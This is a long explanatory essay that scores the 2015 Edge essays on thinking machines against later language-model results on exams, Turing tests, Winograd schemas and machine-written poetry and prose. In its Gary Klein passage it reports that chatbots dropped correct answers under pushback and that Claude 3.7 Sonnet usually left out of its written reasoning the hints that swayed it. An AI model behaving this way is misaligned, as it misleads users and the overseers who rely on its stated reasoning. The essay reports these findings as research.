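# What the 2015 Edge essays on thinking machines expected of language, common sense, creativity and understanding, and what language models have shown since

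## What did the 2015 essays claim, and which claims can be tested?

For its yearly Edge Question, the website Edge.org put one question to a large group of scientists, philosophers, writers and artists and published their short answers together. In January 2015 its editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked, "What do you think about machines that think?" Many of the replies in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) discussed what computers could not do, or would not do any time soon, with language, everyday knowledge, creative work and meaning. The collection records what many well-read people expected almost eight years before ChatGPT, when machines that hold a conversation were not yet an ordinary product. Some of those expectations can now be checked.

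Edge lists 186 responses totaling 131,500 words, about 700 words each. Edge counts responses rather than people, so an essay signed by all three founders of the AI company DeepMind counts once. At least one response, by the artist Katinka Matson, is a picture. The contributors included a museum curator, a playwright and several Nobel laureates. Only a minority built AI systems for a living, and few of those had worked on getting computers to handle language.

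Brockman's prompt also drew the answers away from questions of ability. In it, he treated the debate over whether computers can "really" think as having given way to newer worries, cited Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, and asked whether AIs would want civil rights and what government they would choose for us. Many of the essays therefore deal with risk, jobs or ethics. One is about robot doctors, and another describes a walk across a salt marsh. The essays often mention language only in passing, which is a reason to judge those remarks leniently.

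The essayists disagreed about how closely machines could match humans. Noga Arikha (2015), a scholar at the Warburg Institute in London, did not believe anyone could replicate an "embodied emotional being". But the neuroscientist Kate Jeffery thought it obvious that machines could approximate human intelligence, and the astrophysicist John Mather expected general AI "fairly soon".

### Language technology in early 2015

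The most familiar talking machines were phone assistants such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. Roughly, they turned speech into text, matched the text to one of a limited set of requests (set an alarm, find a restaurant), and either looked up an answer or gave a ready-made one. The novelist Bruce Sterling called Siri an "actress machine" giving a scripted performance on Apple's behalf, which was a fair description of the engineering.

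Marti Hearst, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the progress in speech recognition "unthinkable 10 years ago" and attributed it largely to huge amounts of data, storage and fast networks. She did not think it came from a breakthrough in understanding human thought. She wrote that improvements in language processing came from mimicking what people do.

Machine translation was useful but rough. The big public services still worked mostly by combining phrases from large collections of existing translations. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski described a newer method, still emerging from laboratories, in which researchers had trained neural networks with a short-term memory to translate English sentences into French, with good results. Other networks wrote captions for photographs. Today's language models developed partly from this work.

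In June 2014 the University of Reading staged a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. The chatbot Eugene Goostman was presented by its programmers as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine. After five-minute conversations, a third of the judges took it for a human, and the organisers announced that it had passed. Much of its success came from the persona, which excused its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. Thomas Bass, a professor of English and journalism, joked that thirteen was about right, given what machines were being used for at the time.

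Everyday software was clumsier still. When the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson wrote in an email that she planned a "rendezvous" in Santa Fe, her computer changed the word to "render vows". The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene complained about navigation software that tells a driver to take the second exit at a roundabout when "go straight" would do. He thought the software had no model of what its user knew.

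### How a large language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split the text into short pieces called tokens, feed in a passage, and have the network give a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the passage is "The cat sat on the" and the network gave the correct token, "mat", a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The network learns whatever helps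 it predict, and nobody programs in grammar rules or a list of facts. Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets the network use every earlier token in the passage directly, whereas the translation networks of 2015 read a sentence one word at a time and had to keep it in memory.

After this stage, a network mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example answers written by people and adjust it towards replies that human raters prefer. In more recent systems, they also set it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the steps that led to correct results. When the model is used, it computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The same process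 produces translations, sonnets and computer programs. Many current products also let the model search the web, run code or write out long reasoning before it answers.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and let people chat with a model of this type for free. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. The models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others offer in late 2026 are successors to these.

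### Five kinds of claim

The essays make very different kinds of claims, and evidence from later language models is relevant to only some of them.

1. Reports of what machines could do in 2015. Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, wrote that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, did not know what an "oddity" was.
2. Predictions that an ability would not come soon. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought machines that think were unlikely to exist "in the foreseeable future".
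3. Claims about which research route would work. For the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa, the "only viable approach" to a machine with the brain's attributes was to copy the brain's circuits.
4. Claims that something is impossible. The historian George Dyson held that no individual deterministic machine would ever think in the sense that we think.
5. Claims about what "thinking" means. The psychologist Arnold Trehub wrote that machines cannot think because no machine has a point of view.

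Reports are the easiest claims to check, because they can be compared with the record of 2015, and they are sometimes wrong. Schank also wrote, incorrectly, that Watson depended on Google. During its televised quiz match in 2011, the machine had no internet connection and worked from documents that IBM had stored on it. His broader complaint, that searching text is not thinking, doesn't depend on that detail. Reports describe only the situation in 2015, so a success by 2026 doesn't make them false.

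A prediction that an ability won't come soon can be tested only if it describes the ability well enough to recognise and gives a date. The essays are usually clearer about the ability than about the date.

Contributors disagreed about which research routes could lead to thinking machines. The roboticist Joshua Bongard argued that machines must act in order to think, and must have bodies in order to act. The philosopher Andy Clark disagreed, though he called his view tentative and "possibly outrageous". He supposed that learning machines would have to learn from the words and images people leave online, because no bigger store of general facts about the world exists. He suspected that they would end up with broadly human concepts as a result, and could come to understand baseball without ever having stood or jumped. LLMs are close to the experiment Clark had in mind.

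The anthropologist Scott Atran also made a testable claim. He wrote that if AI kept to its focus at the time on statistical patterns, machines would never capture creative human thought, in which he included forming new scientific hypotheses and even "ordinary language production." The field did keep to statistical learning, on a scale few people pictured in 2015, so his condition holds well enough. But he allowed that such machines might produce ever better sentences and translations, and come "vanishingly close" to passing for human, so fluent text alone does not refute him. Whether machines can form new scientific hypotheses is a more important test.

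One clear counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, while repeated failures don't prove it. In practice, the wording tends to make such claims hard to refute. George Dyson's qualifier "in the sense that we think" lets a defender reply to any achievement that the machine wasn't thinking in that sense. The linguist Daniel Everett left himself more open to refutation when he wrote that no computer can learn a human language, "only bits and combinatorics for special purposes". He then hedged, adding that one ought never to say what science cannot do.

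No test result could refute a claim about what the word "think" means. The clearest example comes from Emanuel Derman, a professor of financial engineering, who reserved mental explanations for mental things. He said he would argue that a machine doesn't think as long as he understood the material explanation of its behaviour. By that rule, a machine could stop counting as a thinking thing just because engineers got better at explaining it. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, thought the dispute was about how people use the word. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether machines think to asking whether submarines swim, and noted that in Russian submarines are said to swim. Norvig advised asking what machines can do instead.

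Judging the essays by performance is sensible, but it leaves out what lies behind the performance, which some contributors cared about. The software designer Kai Krause conceded "all of the semantic prowess of Shakespeare" to AI in advance and said that the link between symbols and the ideas they stand for was missing. Because he had already conceded the performance, no performance could prove him wrong. His claim has to be assessed by argument, perhaps with some help from looking inside the systems.

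### Why scoring is hard, and what two contributors said about pace

Few of the essays gave dates and fewer gave probabilities. Schank said machines were not going to think "any time soon". The biologist Mark Pagel put imaginative machines "a long long way off", while the communication scholar Sheizaf Rafaeli, who expected curious and creative machines, wrote "Soon." The cautious forecasts look right if "soon" means five years, but if it means fifteen, the period runs to 2030 and it is too early to judge. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founders, denied that human-level AI was close and thought the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which suggests a date of roughly 2040. The physicist Frank Tipler gave an earlier date, predicting that hackers would solve the problem of programming human-level intelligence in about twenty years,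 so by 2035.

Standards also shift. Rafaeli complained that whenever a machine reached a goal, from chess to translation, people redefined the goal and stopped calling it intelligence. He had a point, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a program that, like Goostman, technically passes a test through a trick that has little to do with the test's purpose. The fairest method is probably to judge each claim by the ability as its author described it in 2015, and to ask whether machines do it reliably or only in a demonstration.

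Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, came closest to making a forecast that can be scored. He defined general-purpose AI as a system that forms abstract concepts from experience, reasons and plans with them, and acts on the results. He gave it about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and about 10% within thirty. Human intelligence evolved over millions of generations of creatures interacting with a rich environment, and he suspected that matching it would need computation on a scale not much smaller, which would be out of reach for many decades. He got his numbers by roughly multiplying the chance that this analysis was wrong by the somewhat higher odds that AI experts gave.

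Aguirre's two figures imply that he expected the chance per decade to rise more than fourfold after the first ten years. If nothing had arrived by January 2025, the chance left for the following twenty years was (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 9%, which is a little under 5% a decade if spread evenly. But we can learn little from one such forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If no general AI came by 2025, Aguirre's 1% and a rival's 10% would both score very well, at 0.0001 and 0.01. They would score 0.98 and 0.81 if it did come, which are both terrible. Scoring the forecast also requires someone to decide whether the systems of January 2025 fitted his definition.

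The psychologist Steven Pinker offered no figure. He wrote that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". His remark that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been, was more a joke about forecasters than a forecast. He and Aguirre agreed that nothing dramatic was near but disagreed about what to do. Pinker took the slow pace as a reason to relax, since engineers would have plenty of time to correct mistakes along the way. Aguirre thought early general AI would probably be "insane", and that with stakes this high even 99% confidence in a harmless outcome was not enough.

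Pinker made one firmer prediction. He thought a machine could in principle match or exceed the human mind, but that this was unlikely in practice because "we will probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" it would take. This prediction is easier to check than the remark about pace, since it concerns what companies set out to build and how much they spend on it.

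## Can machines now use language and common sense as the sceptics said they could not?

The most testable doubts in the Edge collection came from Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) accepted that machines could think in principle, since "carbon isn't magical". But he thought engineers had made great progress on narrow jobs such as chess and route-finding and hardly any on general intelligence. He wrote that no machine could yet pass an eighth-grade science exam, or work out how to write an essay that would pass a freshman composition class. Translation software could not answer basic questions about a text it had just translated, and no machine could read everything on the Web about war and "plot a decent campaign".

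### Exams, essays and explanations

The first test that machines passed was the science exam, or most of it. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle started Project Aristo in 2014 to answer school science questions, and the first version got well under half of the fourth-grade multiple-choice questions right. In 2016 the best AI system scored only 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on New York State's eighth-grade exam, or 109 of 119 test questions. One question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. To answer that they move more rapidly, a student has to know that melting involves heat, which the question doesn't mention, and that heat speeds particles up.

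But Aristo took only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the exam that students sit. Clark and colleagues also checked whether it was using shortcuts. They retrained one of its components to choose an answer without seeing the question, and it scored 38%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording of the options gave slight clues to the answer. When they raised the number of options from four to eight and picked the new ones to fool the system, scores fell by about 10%. They also went through 30 of Aristo's mistakes by hand. In more than half, it had found no text that supported the right answer, which suggests that it depended heavily on looking things up.

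Diagrams stopped being much of an obstacle once models could take in images. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned a 5, the top mark, in AP Biology, an exam that American high-school students take for college credit, but only a 2 in AP English Language and Composition. Many colleges excuse students from freshman composition if they score well enough on the English exam, usually a 3 or better, so GPT-4 failed something very close to the test Marcus had in mind.

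University markers were more generous. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) entered 63 GPT-4 submissions in real online psychology exams at the University of Reading in England, under the names of 33 invented students. They pasted each question into a standard prompt that asked for references to the literature, and submitted the output almost unchanged. The markers, who did not know about the study, missed 94% of the AI submissions. On average, they graded the AI submissions half a grade boundary above those of real students.

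The grades matter more here than the failure to detect the fakes. They are still not quite an answer to Marcus, because the first-year papers required only 200-word answers, and just 17 of the 63 submissions were full essays, from second- and third-year psychology courses. The real students also worked at home and could have used AI, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, a program that gets above-average marks in a psychology degree could probably pass a first-year writing course.

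People now ask questions about translated texts so routinely that they rarely think of them as a test. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone has been able to ask it to translate a letter and then ask what the writer wanted. The translation engines of 2015 could not take such a question, because they only turned sentences in one language into sentences in another. In 2023 Meta's researchers published Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions in 122 language varieties, based on passages that developers already used to score translation. It comes close to what Marcus described, though the model doesn't have to translate the passage before it answers.

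The war plan is the hardest of his examples to score, because armies keep their plans secret and nobody can fight the same war twice to compare two of them. In 2024 researchers at the US Army's research laboratory had GPT-4 draft plans for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where a simulator could play them out. Planning one simulated battle is a much smaller job than reading the Web and planning a campaign. Current models can search the Web and write a long, organised plan, but whether the plan is "decent" is still a matter of expert opinion.

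John Naughton, a newspaper columnist and Cambridge academic, told Edge that he longed to ask his computer whether Robert Nozick's idea of how the state evolves is really an extreme case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's. His dictation software had just turned the name Bruno Latour into "Banana till", and he thought such an answer was "still a long way off".

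A good answer has to connect two fields. Nozick, an American political philosopher, imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. The strongest agency wins more disputes, which makes membership more valuable and attracts more customers, until that agency dominates the territory. This looks like a network effect, in which a product gains value as more people use it. But in Nozick's account the agency becomes a state only when it also protects the outsiders it forbids to enforce their own rights. Network effects don't explain this last step, which he defended on moral grounds, as compensation. Current chatbots make these points readily. GPT-4 could probably have satisfied Naughton in 2023, although the nearest graded evidence, from Reading, compares it with undergraduates.

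Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, raised a problem that has proved harder to solve. When a satnav tells you to turn left and it seems wrong, he wrote for Edge, you can't ask "Are you sure?" as you would ask a friend holding the map. He argued that AI systems were tools and not collaborators because they could not give meaningful explanations, take the user's perspective or say how plausible their assumptions were. Today's models will answer his question at length, but a driver could not rely on them to stand by a correct answer or to give the real reason for it. When Anthropic researchers told chatbots in 2023 that a correct answer looked wrong and asked "Are you sure?", the models often apologised and abandoned it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its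 written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

### ELIZA and the Turing test

Marcus also wrote that the personal assistants on smartphones were "only modestly better than ELIZA". ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned them into a stock reply. A remark about the user's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. A recent experiment compares ELIZA directly with language models.

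In his Edge essay, *Moral Machines*, the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen (2015) called it "merely a matter of semantics" whether one says that machines think. Eleven years later, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported results from 1,023 short games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They took turns as interrogator and witness, the human whom the interrogator had to tell apart from the machine.

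A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, the win rate should be about 50%. Jones and Bergen told some models only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later ran a second experiment with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

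| System | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, so interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. The result for LLaMa, Meta's model, is weaker than the word "pass" suggests. Against the students it won 49 of 108 games. Coin tosses would usually give between 44 and 64 wins, so the result is consistent with the model being as convincing as a person or somewhat less convincing.

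The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. This recalls Eugene Goostman, whose supposed age and nationality excused his mistakes. Jones and Bergen chose their persona because it had done best of five in a pilot study. They reply that a good excuse is not enough in this version of the test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is fair, but they also concede that the human witnesses might have matched the model if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like."

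With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, and they had learned to expect machines to be polite and know everything. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The test therefore measures how well a machine fits people's idea of a person. It provides good evidence that models can keep up a casual conversation, but little evidence about the general intelligence that Marcus found missing. *Cultural Competence in Context: A Large Language Model Passes the Turing Test in Finland* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, in a small experiment that 36 people completed in May 2026.

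### Common sense

Common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a person draw obvious conclusions nobody has stated, is harder to measure than exam performance. Marcus saw no appreciable progress towards it. He thought a program that had learned to detect cats after ten million video frames was a long way from understanding what a cat is. In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, the physicist Haim Harari (2015) agreed that common sense was "so far, the prerogative of humans", along with the ability to ask meaningful questions, but he worried more that people were losing their common sense. He cited a school text which said that one could see "approximately 100 miles" from a mountain top. A human translator had converted this to "approximately 160.934 km".

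In 2015 many researchers thought Winograd schemas were a good test of common sense in machines. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve easily by using everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is identical in both versions, so a program can't get the answer from grammar. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a replacement for the Turing test, partly because a program can't use jokes or a persona to avoid answering.

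At a public contest in 2016 the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. Researchers then tried language models. One method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the probabilities the model gives to the resulting wordings, such as "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big". Scores rose, and rose much further when researchers trained models on tens of thousands of similar sentences that people were paid to write. By 2019 a model had reached about 90% on the original set, close to human scores. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Marcus wrote in 2022 with Levesque's former collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern and two others, accepts that models have beaten the test but not that they have solved common sense. A model can learn a lot about which words go together from that much practice, and the fixed format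 makes the practice easy.

Later tests were designed to exploit the habits that models pick up from text. SimpleBench, which appeared in 2024, consists of everyday questions with misleading details. In one, somebody drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute, and the model has to say how many whole cubes are left in the pan. The answer is none, because the pan is hot enough to be frying an egg and the ice has melted, but the question includes enough numbers to look like an algebra problem. The best model scored about 42% at first, while a small group of people averaged about 84%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%, and companies have released stronger models since. The questions exposed a real weakness, but it shrank quickly without any special theory of common sense.

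Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, was more specific about what machines lacked. Gopnik (2015), in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?*, granted that computers had become excellent at finding statistical patterns and testing a given hypothesis against data. But they needed enormous amounts of data, much of it already sorted and labelled by people, whereas a baby can learn "kitty-cat" from a few examples. She thought the really hard problem was deciding which of infinitely many hypotheses are worth testing. Small children are strangely good at this, she wrote, and sometimes better than adults. Gopnik (2019), in *AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds*, still judged that the best systems fell far short of what four-year-olds do with ease.

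She is still right about data. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, the model in the Turing test, on about 15 trillion tokens. A child who hears ten million words a year, a generous estimate, would need over a million years to hear that much. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on vast amounts of text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since children also see, touch and move, and, as Marcus argues, evolution has partly prepared them to learn before they are born.

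Psychologists study how children form hypotheses by giving them a box that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it, and asking which objects are blickets. Usually any one blicket is enough, but in a less common version the box lights up only when two are on it together. Adults tend to miss this second rule even when the evidence favours it, while young children find it more easily. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version in which the models could choose what to put on the box. Models of different sizes and from different companies did well with the usual rule and poorly with the other, and their errors were more like adults' than children's. This fits Gopnik's view fairly well, since the models had absorbed adult assumptions from text written by adults. It is also hard to call the failure inhuman, because most adults share it.

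### Did scale or innate knowledge matter more?

Marcus listed three ways AI might be solved: bigger and faster machines, better learning algorithms or even more data, and an understanding of what evolution did when it built the human brain. He bet on the third. He argued that evolution has given people powerful "priors", built-in assumptions that let them make sense of the world from very little data, and that big-data projects were not getting any closer to them.

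The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby went further and told Edge that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence. His reason was what he called the iron law, which says that a program that makes you clever about one thing makes you stupid about others. He argued that brains get around this by combining many specialised programs, such as one for faces and another for how objects move. AI would have to do the same, he said, and adding more transistors would not help.

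Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, told Edge that the real advance had been in computing power and that the popular learning methods were decades old. He bet that tomorrow's thinking machines would be "old algorithms running on faster computers."

Kosko came closest. He didn't foresee the transformer, but developers still adjust a language model's parameters by backpropagation, the old learning rule he cited. Computing power has also increased enormously, though much of the increase came from companies buying chips by the thousand and not only from faster chips.

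Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, so it offers a small, direct comparison of approaches. Some programs searched for matching text or counted which words occur together. One linked facts into a graph and looked for the answer that the graph supported best. Two used language models trained on general text before any training on science questions. Clark and colleagues report that these two contributed most to the system's performance, even on the harder questions. The reasoning programs, which relied much more on human design, did worse.

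Tooby's law is hard to reconcile with language models. The same training method now produces a single model that can translate, write essays, answer exam questions and write computer code, and nobody had to design a specialist for each task. Specialists may form inside the network during training, as a defender of the law could argue, but one algorithm would still have produced them, and Tooby denied that one algorithm could.

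Marcus has not conceded, and now argues that the recent gains came from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with traditional symbolic methods such as explicit rules and programs. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had moved towards this approach without admitting it, after leading deep-learning researchers had spent a decade disparaging it. His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which a language model writes and runs code. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that its core contains a large block of IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points, inside an ordinary deterministic loop. He adds that when a model calls code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. He concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because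 of scaling.

He has a point about tools. A model that can run a calculation doesn't have to guess the result, and companies did add such tools because models alone were unreliable. But if any system that runs ordinary code counts as neurosymbolic, the label is very broad and arguably covers the phone assistants he mocked in 2015. Most of the abilities he listed that year also appeared without the tools. GPT-4 produced the Reading answers from a plain prompt, and the models in the Turing test only wrote messages.

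The reply doesn't quite defend option (c) either, because engineers wrote the IF-THEN rules to make a product work and didn't get them from a study of evolution. Marcus could answer that evolution built in the ability to handle symbols, as he has argued for most of his career. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that AI researchers had to understand the brain first. He is also careful not to oversell the alternative. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but he notes that its makers built it for one purpose and calls the approach a starting point, not a panacea.

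The boldest forecast against the sceptics appeared outside Edge, four months after the essays. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, predicted in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) that computers would have common sense within a decade. He based this forecast on "thought vectors", lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, as word vectors do for words. He noted that with word vectors one can take Paris, subtract France, add Italy and get Rome. He also expected people to chat with computers for fun and to grow attached to them.

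Hinton's decade ended in May 2025. By then many people were chatting with computers for fun, and some had grown very attached to them. Transformers do represent text as vectors, but they keep one for each token instead of compressing a whole sentence into one. His prediction about common sense was comfortably right if judged by the Winograd schemas, but slightly early if judged by SimpleBench, on which the best models that May were still well behind people.

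## Can language models produce original work?

Several contributors expected machines to do much worse at original work than at exams and everyday questions, which have known answers. The artist James Croak wrote that AI was "really very fast database searches" and that machines "can duplicate but not initiate." He thought they could store a record of past art but could not free-associate, as people do, from a lifetime of irrational influences. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, called originality "utterly undemonstrated" in AIs, though he added that nobody understood it in people either. Michael Vassar, who had co-founded the medical research company MetaMed, considered writing a novel "far beyond the abilities of intelligent tools". Andrian Kreye, an editor at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, made the strongest claim: "No computer will ever replace a scientist,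 an artist, an innovator."

Others expected more. Schich (2015), in *Machines Mostly Steal Thoughts But Open A New Era Of Exploration*, agreed that the systems of the day were sophisticated devices for stealing thoughts, but said that people mostly steal theirs too. He thought machines could also steal "potential thoughts", which nobody has had yet but existing work makes likely. Mahler finished nine symphonies, and Schich wondered whether a potential 60th might be as good as the 6th. The artist Matthew Ritchie (2015), in *Reimagining The Self In A Distributed World*, thought it "only a question of time" before a machine could write a symphony, but was more interested in whether it could write a great one.

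These writers were arguing about three things: whether a work is new, whether people value it, and whether the machine chose to make it. Novelty and value don't always go together, as with a pop song that pleases millions of people without containing anything new, or a new theorem that interests almost no one. Croak's word "initiate" covers both novelty and choice, but the evidence on those two is very different.

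### Poems, stories and songs

Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, made a testable prediction in his Edge essay. He thought that if a poet and a machine produced exactly the same poem, it would almost certainly affect readers less when they knew that the machine had written it.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery came close to running this experiment in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They chose five less famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then took the first five short poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style, without discarding bad ones. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than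 chance. In another, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, originality and how moving they were, and tended to rate ChatGPT's higher.

Porter and Machery also told some raters that AI had written the poems and told others that people had. Those who believed a poem came from AI judged it more negatively, eWeek reports, so Dolan was right, at least about ratings.

The preference for the machine's poems is less impressive once one reads them. Ernest Davis, one of Marcus's co-authors on Winograd schemas, read all fifty for *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) and found no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception about a greedy merchant. He also found a crude rule for telling the machine's poems from the poets', which attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas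 rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of each group. Some of the imitations copied the poets' own lines. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one "Dickinson" began with a whole stanza of Dickinson's.

Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. But the more experienced readers were no better at telling which poems were AI-written, and ChatGPT-3.5 was already a weak model by 2024.

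*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, 2025) describes a later comparison with better writers and more demanding readers. Writers with graduate training in creative writing and three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 159 readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the researchers only prompted the chatbots, but preferred the machine's passages, for both style and quality, when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works.

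This is evidence against the view that machine prose is always recognisably bad. But it is only weak evidence of originality, because the task was imitation, and Croak had already granted that machines could duplicate.

Vassar's example was a whole novel. Machines have been able to produce book-length text easily for some time, and in September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day amid concern about machine-written books. Vassar was wrong within a decade if "writing a novel" means producing a long, readable story. But 450-word passages can't show whether a machine can write a good novel, because a novelist has to keep a plot and characters going for hundreds of pages.

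A stronger objection to machine writing is that it is formulaic, though a reader who sees only one example may find it fresh. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell mostly into two groups, a larger one built around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Davis had noticed the same thing on a small scale in ChatGPT's five imitations of T. S. Eliot, all of which contain the word "city" or "cityscape". This repetition is roughly what one would expect from a system that learns which words are likely and then learns which replies raters like.

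Using the models can also make people's writing more alike. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers judged very short stories more creative when the writers could get ideas from GPT-4, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without its help.

Dolan's effect shows up in painting too. In an experiment in *Humans versus AI* (2023), viewers saw two abstract paintings, both by people, and tended to prefer whichever one the researchers had randomly labelled as human-made. In another experiment, viewers judged AI art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically making it, so they may partly be rewarding effort. Without labels, the preference can reverse. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024), people could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more.

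It is less clear that the bias changes what people do. In 2025 the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson reported an experiment with a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They told half of about 650 readers that ChatGPT wrote it and the rest that Brown did. The readers who knew it was ChatGPT's rated the story as more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much money and time as the others to read the ending.

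The music streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically generated by software set up to collect royalties. By these figures, very few people choose to listen to AI-generated music. The figures don't reliably measure its quality, though, because Deezer labels the tracks and excludes them from its recommendations, and most new songs by people also find hardly any listeners.

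Something close to Ritchie's symphony was performed in October 2021, when an orchestra in Bonn played a completion of Beethoven's sketches for a tenth symphony. A machine-learning system had proposed continuations, and a team of musicians and scholars had picked the ones they liked. Few critics thought the result was great Beethoven. Schich had expected something like this process when he wrote that innovation would become a matter of finding the right thought among all the possible ones, and in Bonn people did the finding.

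### New mathematics

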